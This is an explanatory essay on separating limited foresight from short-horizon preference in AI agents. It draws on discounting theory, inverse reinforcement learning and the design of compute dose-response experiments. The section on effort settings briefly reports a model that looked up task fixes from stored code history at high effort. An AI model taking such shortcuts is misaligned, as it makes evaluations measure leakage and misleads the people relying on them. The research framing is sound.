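# Varying inference-time compute and search depth to test how far ahead AI agents can see

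## How can an agent that cannot see far look the same as one that does not care?

Short-sighted behaviour means choosing a nearer gain over a better long-run option. Economists and psychologists have long studied it in people, and researchers in artificial intelligence also see it in agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions to gain some reward. A chess program may take a pawn and lose its queen a few moves later, or a language model managing a shared fish stock may catch all the fish in the first season.

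Two different faults can lead an agent to make a short-sighted choice. An agent with limited foresight does not work out consequences beyond some distance, though it would care about them (that is, give them weight in its choice) if it did. An agent with a short-horizon preference gives little or no weight to outcomes beyond some delay, even when it knows about them. Both faults can produce the same action, so the cause cannot be identified from the action alone. One way to separate them is to give the same agent more computation before it chooses and check whether its choices shift towards the longer term.

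### Three ways to spend more computation on a choice

Inference-time compute is the computation that an already trained system uses to make a decision. It can vary from one decision to the next, while the system's parameters stay as training set them.

Language models use inference-time compute mostly on reasoning tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and a model writes its output one token at a time. A reasoning model writes out its working first and can draw on it in everything it writes afterwards, including the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, a problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Developers can raise or lower the amount with an effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "xhigh". The setting only influences the amount, since at any level the model still uses fewer tokens on an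 easy task than on a hard one.

A network can also compute for longer without writing anything, by passing its internal state through the same layers again. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that does this. Its opening layers turn the text into internal vectors, a middle block of four layers reworks those vectors as many times as the user chooses, and its closing layers predict the next token. The model has only eight distinct layers, but 32 passes through the middle block give it an effective depth of 132. More passes improved its scores on reasoning tests, and scores levelled off after fewer passes on an easy set of science questions than on a set of school mathematics problems. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra pass runs the whole shared block again, so the wait grows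 with the number of passes.

Tree search is the oldest of the three. The program lists the actions available from the present position, works out the position each one leads to, and repeats this from each new position until it runs out of time or reaches a set limit. Game programs search over board positions. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that do the same with language models, where each "position" is a half-finished piece of reasoning.

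An agent can use more compute without looking further ahead. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes lengthening one line of reasoning from sampling many complete answers and voting among them, and warns against treating such methods as interchangeable amounts on a single scale. If each of a hundred sampled answers considers only the next move, voting among them does not make the agent look further ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for beam search, a method that keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans and discards the rest. If the method keeps *B* plans, and there are *B* + 1 worthless first moves that score well immediately and one excellent move that scores poorly, it discards the excellent move at the first step. Such an example exists for any *B*, because keeping more plans does not change a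 score that reflects only the immediate result.

### Where the looking stops

Lookahead depth is the number of future steps an agent takes into account when making a choice. In a 1959 *IBM Journal* article on a checkers program, Samuel explained that this depth has to be limited because exploring every path through a game would involve perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move. The program therefore usually looked at least three moves ahead in the opening, went further where captures were pending, and never went beyond 20.

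The program could not determine who would win from the positions where it stopped searching, so it scored them, mostly by the number of pieces on each side, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. It then passed the scores back to the current position, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. Such a score is called a leaf evaluation, an estimate that a search uses in place of everything that could happen after the position where it stops. A program that could search to the end of the game would not need one, since it would only have to check, as Samuel put it, whether the machine was still in the game.

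A deep search can still lead to a bad choice if its leaf evaluation is poor. For example, a chess program that evaluates positions by counting pieces might stop searching just after its queen captures a protected knight. It counts the knight as a gain, even though the opponent can take the queen on the next move. A good leaf evaluation can make up for a shallow search because it carries information about a future that the search never reaches. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (Islah and Light, 2025) draws a comparison with AlphaGo, in which trained networks estimated what lay beyond the search. The paper's own economic agents forecast prices for a set number of periods and treat them as constant after that.

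### The two formulas

Limited foresight in its barest form has no leaf evaluation at all. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the reward that arrives at once when the agent takes action *a*, and *r<sub>t</sub>* the reward that arrives *t* steps later if the agent makes the best choices it can see in between. An agent with lookahead depth *k* gives the action the value

$$Q_k(a) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_k .$$

Rewards inside the window count in full, and rewards beyond it count as zero. Wang and colleagues use the same sum but count the immediate reward as the first step, so theirs ends at *k* − 1. A leaf evaluation adds a final term that estimates the value of the position reached at the edge of the window.

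The usual model of short-horizon preference has no window. The sum runs over all future steps, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$Q_\gamma(a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

This is exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting. At γ = 1 the agent is perfectly patient. At γ = 0.7 a reward loses 30 per cent of its remaining weight with each step of delay.

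The depth limit and the discount are independent, and one agent can have both. Samuel's checkers program limited its search depth and also took a small amount off a score each time it passed the score back by one move. Without that deduction, a program with two kings against one would score every path as a win and have no basis for choosing the direct one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people with each setting separately, lowering the discount factor γ in one model and stopping the calculation after *h* steps in another. It classifies both models as "myopic".

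### Three now or ten later

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now or a reward of 10 after four steps, but not both. A patient agent with a lookahead depth of two takes the 3, because it finds no reward for waiting within two steps and so compares 3 with 0. An agent that sees all four steps but discounts rewards by a factor of 0.7 per step also takes the 3, because it values the later reward at 10 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.4.

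If the patient agent's search depth increases from two to four, it sees the 10, counts it at full value, and switches to it. The discounter could already see the 10, so extra depth doesn't change its choice. It keeps taking the 3 as long as its discount factor is below about 0.74.

The difference matters because more compute may remove a limit on foresight but should not remove a preference. An agent that ignores distant consequences in a low-compute test because it cannot foresee them may therefore begin to act on them when it has more compute.

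A depth of four is enough here only because the reward of 10 arrives at step four. In this task, the required lookahead, meaning the smallest depth at which the agent can see which choice is better, equals the delay before the reward. In other tasks the two differ, since a payment due in ten years may take a single line of reasoning to foresee. No fixed depth is enough for every task. Wang and colleagues construct worlds in which every reward lies just beyond the steps the agent considers and a tie-breaking rule favours the worthless option. In a 21-step episode, an agent that sums rewards over three steps loses at least five times the largest single reward, and one that sums over nine steps still loses twice that reward.

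Raising the later reward can distinguish the two agents. If it rises from 10 to 13, the discounter waits, because 13 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> is just over 3. The agent with a search depth of two takes the 3 even if the later reward is a million. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) states formally the general point that weights that drop to zero after a set number of steps are not a rescaled exponential discount. Its models of people crossing roads and overtaking cars hold the discount factor at 0.99 and vary only the number of steps over which they add up reward explicitly. A learned estimate covers the remaining steps.

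### Adding the same delay to both rewards

Delaying both rewards by the same number of steps can also reveal a difference between the agents, without any change in compute. For an exponential discounter, each added step multiplies both values by 0.7, so their order never changes. For an agent with a window, the added delay can put the larger reward outside the window while the smaller one stays inside. The table shows the choices of three agents. The hyperbolic discounter in the last row weights a reward after *t* steps by 1/(1 + *t*), which falls steeply at first and then flattens.

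| Agent | 3 now or 10 after four steps | Both one step later | Both five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, lookahead depth of four | takes 10 | takes 3 | sees neither |
| Exponential discounter, γ = 0.7 | takes 3 | takes 3 | takes 3 |
| Hyperbolic discounter | takes 3 | takes 10 | takes 10 |

A reversal is therefore evidence against exponential discounting, but only weak evidence of limited foresight, because a hyperbolic discounter also reverses, and does so purely because of its preferences. People often behave like the hyperbolic discounter in the last row. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. It also shows that, among discounting rules that depend only on the length of the delay, exponential discounting is the only one that never leads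 an agent to change its plans as time passes.

Added delay moves the agent with a window towards the smaller reward and the hyperbolic discounter towards the larger, so the direction of the reversal looks like a clue to which agent is which, though a fragile one. If the first agent's leaf evaluation assigns a value of 5 to the position just short of the reward of 10, its reversal at one step of added delay disappears.

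An agent that cannot see far and one that cares less about later rewards can both keep postponing a plan they never carry out. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the present step and the next one, in a world where stopping pays 1/2 now, 2/3 a step later, 3/4 a step after that, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait once more, so it never collects anything. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a simulated hyperbolic discounter similarly took a small instant reward at every step while planning to leave for a better one shortly afterwards. At every other hyperbolic setting in that experiment, the agent kept to its plans, so an agent that never reverses its plans may still have a hyperbolic preference. The agent also had a separate search horizon of ten steps, which hid a further delayed reward from it.

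### Why fitting a model to the choices does not settle it

A researcher could collect many choices and see which formula fits them best. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for language models playing games about shared resources, with one parameter for discounting and another for how often the model considers only the current step. They note that the explanations can trade off against each other, because a small contribution to a common pot may reflect little concern for the other player, limited planning, or discounting of future benefits. At the extreme, the two formulas are identical, since a depth of zero and a discount factor of zero both leave only the immediate reward.

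Much of the literature does not try to separate an agent's inability to see far ahead from its indifference to the future. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) fits a planning horizon to people in a repeated game of trust and interprets a short one as a sign of "cognitive limitations or impulsive behaviour", so one number covers both causes. *Why wait?* (2026) describes a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as reducing an AI agent's discounting, although a larger window changes what the agent has in view and need not change its patience. The same work lists intrinsic impatience as only one of three broad origins of discounting. Noisy estimates of the future can also make a patient agent look impatient, which is called as-if discounting.

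An agent that cannot see far is hardest to tell from one that does not care when the second agent stops caring at a sharp cutoff. Lattimore and Hutter define a "constant horizon" rule under which an agent gives full weight to rewards within a set number of steps and none to anything later. They present the rule as a description of what the agent cares about, and then note that game programs searching to a fixed depth behave the same way. Written out, the rule is the truncated sum *Q<sub>k</sub>*. So choices made at one fixed depth, however many, cannot distinguish a patient agent that sees four steps from an agent that sees the fifth and gives it no weight. Distinguishing them requires changing the depth.

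## What must be true for extra compute to tell the two apart?

Giving an agent more compute can show why it made a short-sighted choice only if three premises hold:

1. With little compute, the agent takes the nearer gain although another option is better in the long run.
2. Extra compute increases the agent's lookahead depth.
3. Extra compute leaves the agent's values alone.

If these conditions hold and the agent switches to the long-run option when given more compute, its earlier choice was due to limited foresight. Its values did not change, so it already cared about the later outcome. If the agent keeps taking the nearer gain, a short-horizon preference becomes more likely. This second inference is weaker, because the extra compute may not have let the agent look far enough ahead.

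### Why one compute level cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

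A less contrived pair that also fits any behaviour combines a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, an agent that takes 3 now over 10 later has made no mistake, because its reward function rewards only taking the 3. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule the pair out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argue that in any reasonable programming language the greedy pair is among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

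The test can rule out a greedy planner only by assuming that the reward function stays fixed while the planner looks further ahead. Without that assumption, a greedy planner with a different reward function for each amount of inference-time compute would fit all the recorded choices, however many amounts the experimenter tried. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

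Their theorem concerns an observer who knows only the behaviour and the environment. Someone who runs a search program also knows the depth, because the code sets it. A person testing a language model can set an effort level or a token limit, but still has to infer the depth.

### Is the nearer gain really the worse choice?

An experimenter who calls a choice short-sighted assumes that the agent was trying to earn the rewards offered. A language model in a game scored by points may not be trying to earn them. It may also have chosen at random, which repeated trials can reveal.

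Doubt about whether the later reward will arrive is harder to exclude. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, point out that a constant risk of losing a promised reward makes a patient agent act exactly like an exponential discounter. The agent that discounted by 0.7 per step in the earlier example could equally be a patient one that expects a 30 per cent chance of losing the reward at each step. Extra compute need not change that expectation, so the agent may keep taking the 3 at every dose and appear to have a short-horizon preference. Gabaix and Laibson suggest asking people how likely they think the later payment is. An experimenter can ask an AI agent the same question, or guarantee the reward in the rules of the task.

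### Does extra compute make the agent look further?

Compute can grow while search depth stays the same, as with majority voting and beam search. Even a deeper search may not look far enough ahead. For example, going from two steps to three does not reveal a reward at step four.

Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, build a model of human choice in which more thinking always extends the view. A person maximises

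$$\int_0^S u(x_t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt ,$$

where *u*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) is the utility of what the person receives at time *t*, *r* is a true discount rate, and *S* is the furthest point that the person has mentally simulated. More attention raises *S* and leaves *r* unchanged. The model therefore contains the second and third premises as assumptions. The paper is purely theoretical, and Newall and Peacey explain that they lack the resources to test it convincingly.

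An experimenter can check depth separately by asking the agent to forecast. If the agent at a high dose correctly predicts that waiting leads to a reward of 10 at step four, and takes the 3 anyway, too little depth no longer explains the choice. If it cannot make the prediction, the experimenter can't infer anything about its preferences from its failure to switch. The forecast is imperfect evidence, though, because an agent can answer a direct question about step four without having considered that step when it chose.

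### The exclusion assumption

The third premise, the exclusion assumption, is that compute changes how far ahead the agent sees but not what it values. The name comes from a method economists use for a closely related problem.

Economists cannot recover a person's discount factor from a record of choices alone, because for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of utilities fits the record exactly. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains this result and credits it to Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar. Researchers therefore often fix the factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that treating the factor as known is still common.

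To learn the discount factor from the choices, economists need an exclusion restriction, which is something that changes a person's future payoffs but not their present ones. Abbring and Daljord take an example from research on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same at $1,000 of yearly spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 the patient is closer to paying full price. A patient who cuts back before reaching $2,510 is responding to a future price, whereas one who gives the future no weight cuts back only after passing $2,510.

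Even this may not yield a single answer. In one of Abbring and Daljord's worked examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well, because someone who cares little about a large future change can respond as strongly as someone who cares a great deal about a small one. Magnac and Thesmar obtained a unique value by restricting what they call the "current value", a comparison between two whole sequences of choices, but Abbring and Daljord argue that few real situations satisfy this restriction. More unknowns also require more restrictions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two to narrow down a discount function with two parameters.

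The compute test reverses the economists' procedure. The economists change what lies ahead, assume that people foresee it correctly, and infer how much weight people give it. In their model, a Medicare patient who had never heard of the price jump would therefore look like someone with a discount factor near zero. Experimenters running the compute test change how far the agent sees, assume that the weight it gives the future stays fixed, and infer what it was missing.

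Holding values fixed makes the inference easier. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that if two agents have the same reward function but sufficiently different discount rates or environments, at most one reward function fits both agents, apart from an added constant. One agent run at two doses of compute resembles such a pair.

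That proof assumes the discount rates are known. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but still assume the agents share a reward function. In their experiments with more than two agents, only a small range of discount factors allowed any single reward function to fit all the agents. By analogy, this suggests using at least three doses of compute. It also suggests a partial check on the exclusion assumption, because if no single reward function fits the choices at every dose, either the values changed or the model of planning is wrong.

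The analogy is limited because the agents in both papers discount exponentially, and an agent with a sharp cutoff does not. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of agents that discount non-exponentially doesn't provide enough information about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

A more direct check removes the need for foresight. The experimenter describes both outcomes in full, including their delays, and asks the agent to choose between them at each level of compute. If the choices change with the level, extra compute has probably changed the agent's values, as some experiments on language models suggest it can.

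### A patient agent that looks impatient

The agents discussed so far either see a later reward or miss it. Gabaix and Laibson study an agent that has no time preference and sees every reward, but sees distant ones less accurately.

Let *u* be the true value of a reward that arrives after *t* steps. Before the agent thinks about it, it expects rewards of this kind to be worth zero on average, with variance σ<sub>*u*</sub><sup>2</sup>. The agent then simulates the future and obtains a signal *s* = *u* + ε. The error ε averages zero, and its variance, σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup>*t*, grows in proportion to the delay. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives the agent's best estimate as

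$$E[u \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 t}\, s = \frac{s}{1 + at}, \qquad a = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2} .$$

The errors cancel over many choices, so the estimate averages *u*/(1 + *at*). The agent therefore acts like a hyperbolic discounter, but only because it trusts its view of distant rewards less. This is as-if discounting. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fits an ordinary discounting model to the agent's choices will recover 1/(1 + *at*) and mistake it for a time preference.

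More compute can shrink the error. Gabaix and Laibson remark in a footnote that averaging *n* simulations divides the variance of the noise by *n*. They do not develop the point, but the new weight follows at once from the formula above:

$$\frac{1}{1 + at/n} .$$

The table shows this for *a* = 0.1 and a reward ten steps away. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. The last column adds a true time preference, a discount of 0.95 per step, which multiplies each weight by 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60.

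| Independent simulations | Weight given by a patient agent | Weight given by an agent with a true discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Suppose two agents can each take a reward of 7 now or 10 after ten steps. The patient agent values the later reward at 5 on average with one simulation and at 9.1 with ten, so it becomes more likely to wait. The discounting agent's average estimate rises from 3.0 to 5.4 but never passes 6, so with enough simulations it settles on taking the 7 now. Because its estimate levels off below 7, we can infer that it prefers the earlier reward.

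A small rise in choices of the later reward at low doses of compute can be misleading. If the values the agent expects have a standard deviation of 10, the discounter picks the later reward in about 9 per cent of choices with one simulation, 18 per cent with ten and 4 per cent with a hundred. With one simulation, it gives the signal so little weight that an error seldom raises its estimate above 7. With ten, it gives the signal more weight, and the errors are still large enough to raise the estimate above 7 fairly often. With a hundred, the errors are very small. Choices at high doses are therefore better evidence of a preference than the initial change in the curve.

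The calculation fails if the simulations share an error, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. Samples from one language model come from the same parameters and may all rest on the same false belief. If two thirds of the error variance is common to every simulation, and the agent allows for this, a patient agent's weight levels off at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.60. The true discounter's weight also levels off at 0.60, so the height of the plateau can no longer distinguish the two agents. An agent that wrongly treats the shared error as independent will grow confident in a mistaken estimate.

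The agent's prior expectation also matters. An agent that expects distant rewards to be worth 1 on average will overrate one that is really worth 0.5, and further simulation will lower its estimate. It may then switch to a nearer reward worth 0.6 because it is better informed, not because it has become less patient.

### Evidence from people

Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova that comes close to varying inference-time compute in people. Some participants decided immediately how to divide a task between the present and a later date, while others had an hour to think first. Those who had the hour chose more patiently.

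*Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) extends the noise model by letting people decide how precisely to simulate. Precision takes effort, and larger rewards justify more effort. The model therefore predicts that people will discount large rewards less, as earlier studies had found, and choose between them more consistently. The prediction about consistency helps to distinguish this explanation from a simple time preference, which gives no reason for choices to become more consistent as rewards grow.

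Gershman and Bhui first re-analysed data from 1,382 people, who had each reported when an immediate and a delayed reward seemed equally attractive. The size of the rewards differed between people, and some had to justify their answers. Those who gave justifications discounted less (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in discount rate was 0.064 to 0.155), and their discount rates varied less. Both effects were smaller for large rewards, as the model predicts if people already think harder about those. Writing a justification resembles using more compute. But each person took part in only one condition, so the data do not show any individual becoming more patient.

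Their second data set covered 1,284 people who all faced the same 27 choices. The noise model explained these choices better than several standard discounting models, with a probability above 0.99 of being the most common pattern among the participants. In a new experiment with 221 people, Gershman and Bhui varied the spread of the rewards while keeping their average and range the same. As predicted, a wider spread weakened the link between reward size and consistency but did not affect the link between reward size and discounting. However, a flexible hyperbolic model fitted best in this experiment, with a probability of 0.61. The evidence supports noisy foresight as one cause of human impatience, but Gershman and Bhui do not rule out a true time preference as well.

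### An agent that does not care has no reason to look

If people choose how hard to think about the future, their values can affect how far ahead they see. An agent that gives later outcomes no weight gains nothing by working them out. Its shallow search would then result from its preference, which would make the two faults harder to tell apart.

Research on planning suggests that people do ration their thinking in this way. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats careful analysis as a decision that itself takes effort, so someone fairly happy with an existing plan may rationally keep it without studying the alternatives. As its title indicates, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* connects the time players take over a move with the value of thinking further. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes planning as a balance between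 accuracy and mental resources, in which people may drop a whole branch of possibilities once it looks unpromising. Someone who cares little about distant rewards may therefore drop a branch because its reward is distant.

Gabaix and Laibson allow for this in a second version of their model, where the agent decides how many details of a future event to imagine. Under one simple assumption about the effort this takes, the as-if weight falls in proportion to 1/*t* when accuracy about the future matters as much as accuracy about the present. If the value of accuracy falls in proportion to the delay, the weight falls as 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>. An agent that cares less about the future therefore also predicts it less accurately.

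The test can mislead when an agent's impatience affects whether it looks ahead. Take the choice between 3 now and 10 after four steps, and suppose that looking four steps ahead carries a penalty of 5 and that the agent has a rough idea of what looking will gain it. A patient agent stands to gain 7, so it looks. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later reward at about 6.6, so it stands to gain only 3.6 and does not look. If extra compute cuts the penalty to 2, the second agent looks, finds the 10 and switches. The switch correctly shows that it would care about the 10 once it saw it, but not that it is patient, since its mild impatience was part of the reason it had not looked.

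Experimenters can fix this by not leaving the agent to decide whether to look ahead. They can set the search depth directly or state the later outcome in the task. If the agent still takes the 3 when it can see the 10, it doesn't give the 10 enough weight, however it usually searches. If it takes the 10, it cares enough to wait, and experimenters still need to explain why it doesn't look ahead unprompted. Raising the later reward is also a cleaner test when the search depth is fixed, because a larger reward may otherwise prompt a deeper search as well as outweigh the agent's discounting.

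Search habits alone are a poor guide to patience. *Temporal Discounting and Search Habits* found that how people gather information is related to how patient they are, but that the relation was the opposite of the one found in earlier experiments, which used a different task.

### What each explanation predicts

Extra compute can still help an impatient agent. Suppose it must choose among several contracts that all pay today, and finding the best one takes a long calculation. With more compute, it should choose better contracts while still turning down larger payments that arrive later. This would be much stronger evidence of a short-horizon preference than a failure to switch to the later payments alone, because it shows that the extra compute improved the agent's reasoning. If neither kind of choice changes, the compute may have had no effect.

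| Explanation | Choice between now and later as compute rises | Choice when the task states the later outcome | Near-term gains as compute rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Switches to the long-run option once depth reaches the required lookahead | Long-run option at every dose | Improve where they take working out |
| As-if discounting with independent errors | Moves gradually to the long-run option and becomes more consistent | Long-run option, if the statement removes the uncertainty | Improve where they take working out |
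| Short-horizon preference | Settles on the nearer gain | Nearer gain at every dose | Improve, as the agent gets better at securing them |
| Limited foresight and a true discount together | Switches only if the later reward is large enough to outweigh the discount | Same choice at every dose, set by the discount | Improve where they take working out |
| Extra compute does not extend lookahead | Keeps the nearer gain | Long-run option, if the agent is patient | May improve where they need no lookahead |
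| Extra compute changes values | May move either way | Changes with the dose | No clear prediction |

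## How is a dose-response experiment on foresight set up?

In a dose-response experiment, one agent does the same tasks at several levels of inference-time compute. Each level is a dose, and the dose-response curve plots the share of long-run choices against the dose. The predictions in the table above hold only if a higher dose extends the agent's lookahead and changes little else. Every practical way of raising the dose has side effects, so experimenters need to know what else each method changes.

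### Dials on a language model

The effort setting is the easiest way to vary inference-time compute, but the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the setting on Claude models, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It affects the visible answer and the model's use of outside tools as well as its reasoning. A level such as "high" may also be a different dose on different models. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Claude reads more files and checks more of its work at higher effort when it works as a coding agent. At lower effort, it is more inclined to stop and ask the user for context.

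*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects in eight models. In one set of programming tasks, the stored history of the code could reveal the fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked the fix up on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 per cent at the "xhigh" setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. A foresight experiment could go wrong in the same way if an agent at high effort finds the later reward in the task's files instead of working it out.

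Developers also build effort settings in different ways. Sun and colleagues explain that gpt-oss learned in training to follow an effort keyword, Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, and a model called Inkling was trained with an effort value combined with a penalty for each token. A model trained with such a penalty might take the nearer gain at low effort partly because that finishes the task in fewer tokens. The setting would then change the model's goal, which would break the exclusion assumption.

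A token cap sets a firm upper limit on the dose but can also cut off the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with caps from 8 to 1,024 tokens. The model's score rose from 0.08 to 93.18 per cent, largely because the lowest cap cut off every response and the highest cut off only 0.2 per cent. With explicit reasoning switched on and a cap of 256, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and had none left for the answer.

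Long reasoning can cause the same failure. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens for reasoning in a single call and hit its 64,000-token output limit before it finished the visible answer. Experimenters should therefore count unfinished answers separately from short-sighted choices.

A forced switch avoids most of this trouble. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends it, and the model uses the remaining tokens to answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that this controls the dose more directly than asking for a certain length in the prompt. But it can cut the reasoning off at any point, perhaps just before the model compares the two options.

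Forced continuation does the opposite: the experimenter suppresses the end marker and appends the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls both techniques "budget forcing". "Wait" is an awkward word for a foresight test, in which waiting is one of the options, and it may also hint that the first answer was wrong. Continuation can also make the model's answers more random. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested it on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and attributed most of the early gain in accuracy to more varied answers, not better reasoning. With further continuation, randomness rose steeply and accuracy fell.

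Experimenters can also keep the total number of tokens fixed and compare one long attempt with several short ones. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), for example, compares a single call of 6,000 thinking tokens with three calls of 2,000 each. This comparison is a useful control for a foresight test because parallel attempts can reduce noise but do not extend lookahead. If three short attempts yield as many long-run choices as one long attempt, the extra tokens probably helped by reducing noise.

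### Dials on a search program or a network

Tree depth is the most direct variable to change, because it fixes the number of moves that a program looks ahead. Changing it also changes which positions the leaf evaluation scores, so a choice may shift because the evaluation happens to be more or less accurate on the new positions. Increasing search breadth, the number of alternatives the program considers at each step, can uncover a good first move that the program previously discarded, without any added depth.

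Many game programs set the number of simulations instead. In Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation follows one path down the tree, evaluates the position at the end, and updates the estimates along that path. More simulations usually make the tree both deeper and wider. They also average more evaluations and reduce the influence of the program's initial guess about which moves are good. An experimenter who varies the number of simulations should record the depth the tree reached.

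A network that carries an internal state from one moment to the next can run for extra thinking steps before it acts, as in the Sokoban corridor levels discussed later. The environment has to stay paused during these steps, or thinking will use up time the agent needs for acting. Running too many extra steps may also put the network into internal states it never reached in training.

### The dose offered and the dose used

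Models often use more or less compute than they are allotted. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to reason for 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and when he asked for 1,024 it used 735, so quadrupling the request increased reasoning only 1.7-fold. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request and recorded medians of 420 and 387 tokens per turn. The paper therefore treats the two settings as samples of the same model, not as two levels of effort.

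Some models decide for each request whether to reason at all, as Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* explains. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked models to judge whether someone had broken a rule. In a small follow-up at high effort, only 3 of Claude Sonnet 5's 24 responses came with a reasoning trace.

A flat curve may therefore mean that the dose never changed, so experimenters should report the tokens used in each condition. Plotting choices against tokens used can mislead, because a model tends to reason longer on tasks that are hard for it. Long reasoning could then be correlated with bad choices even if it improves every one of them. When patients in a medical trial do not take their tablets, researchers usually still compare them by the treatment assigned. Experimenters can likewise compare choices by the dose offered, and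 use the token counts to check that the dose changed how much the model reasoned.

Together, the two measures can give an estimate of the effect of reasoning itself. Suppose a higher setting makes a model reason on an extra 20 per cent of its runs and raises the share of long-run choices by 10 percentage points. If the setting affects choices only through reasoning, then reasoning changed the choice in half of those extra runs. That assumption is doubtful for agents with tools, because effort settings have side effects.

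### Grading tasks by required lookahead

A curve from a single task could rise for many reasons, so the core design varies both dose and required lookahead. The agent attempts tasks that need one step of lookahead, two steps, four steps and so on, each at every dose. If limited foresight causes the short-sighted choices, the agent should switch to the later option at a low dose on tasks that need little lookahead and at a higher dose on tasks that need more. A general drift towards later rewards would raise all the curves together. Including tasks in which the later option is worse also helps, because an agent that has started to favour waiting regardless of the task will get these wrong.

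*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* shows one way to grade such tasks. Participants had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid on a phone screen, collecting every gem without passing through the same point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others.

To measure how much planning a puzzle needed, the researchers wrote eight planners. A planner of depth *n* lists every path that collects *n* gems, takes the shortest, and repeats from where that path ends. It cannot turn back. A puzzle requires a depth of 5 if the planner of depth 5 can solve it and the planners of depths 1 to 4 cannot. The 90 puzzles came in three map sizes, each with ten puzzles of depth 1, ten of depths 2 to 4 and ten of depths 5 to 8, so a larger map did not necessarily require more lookahead.

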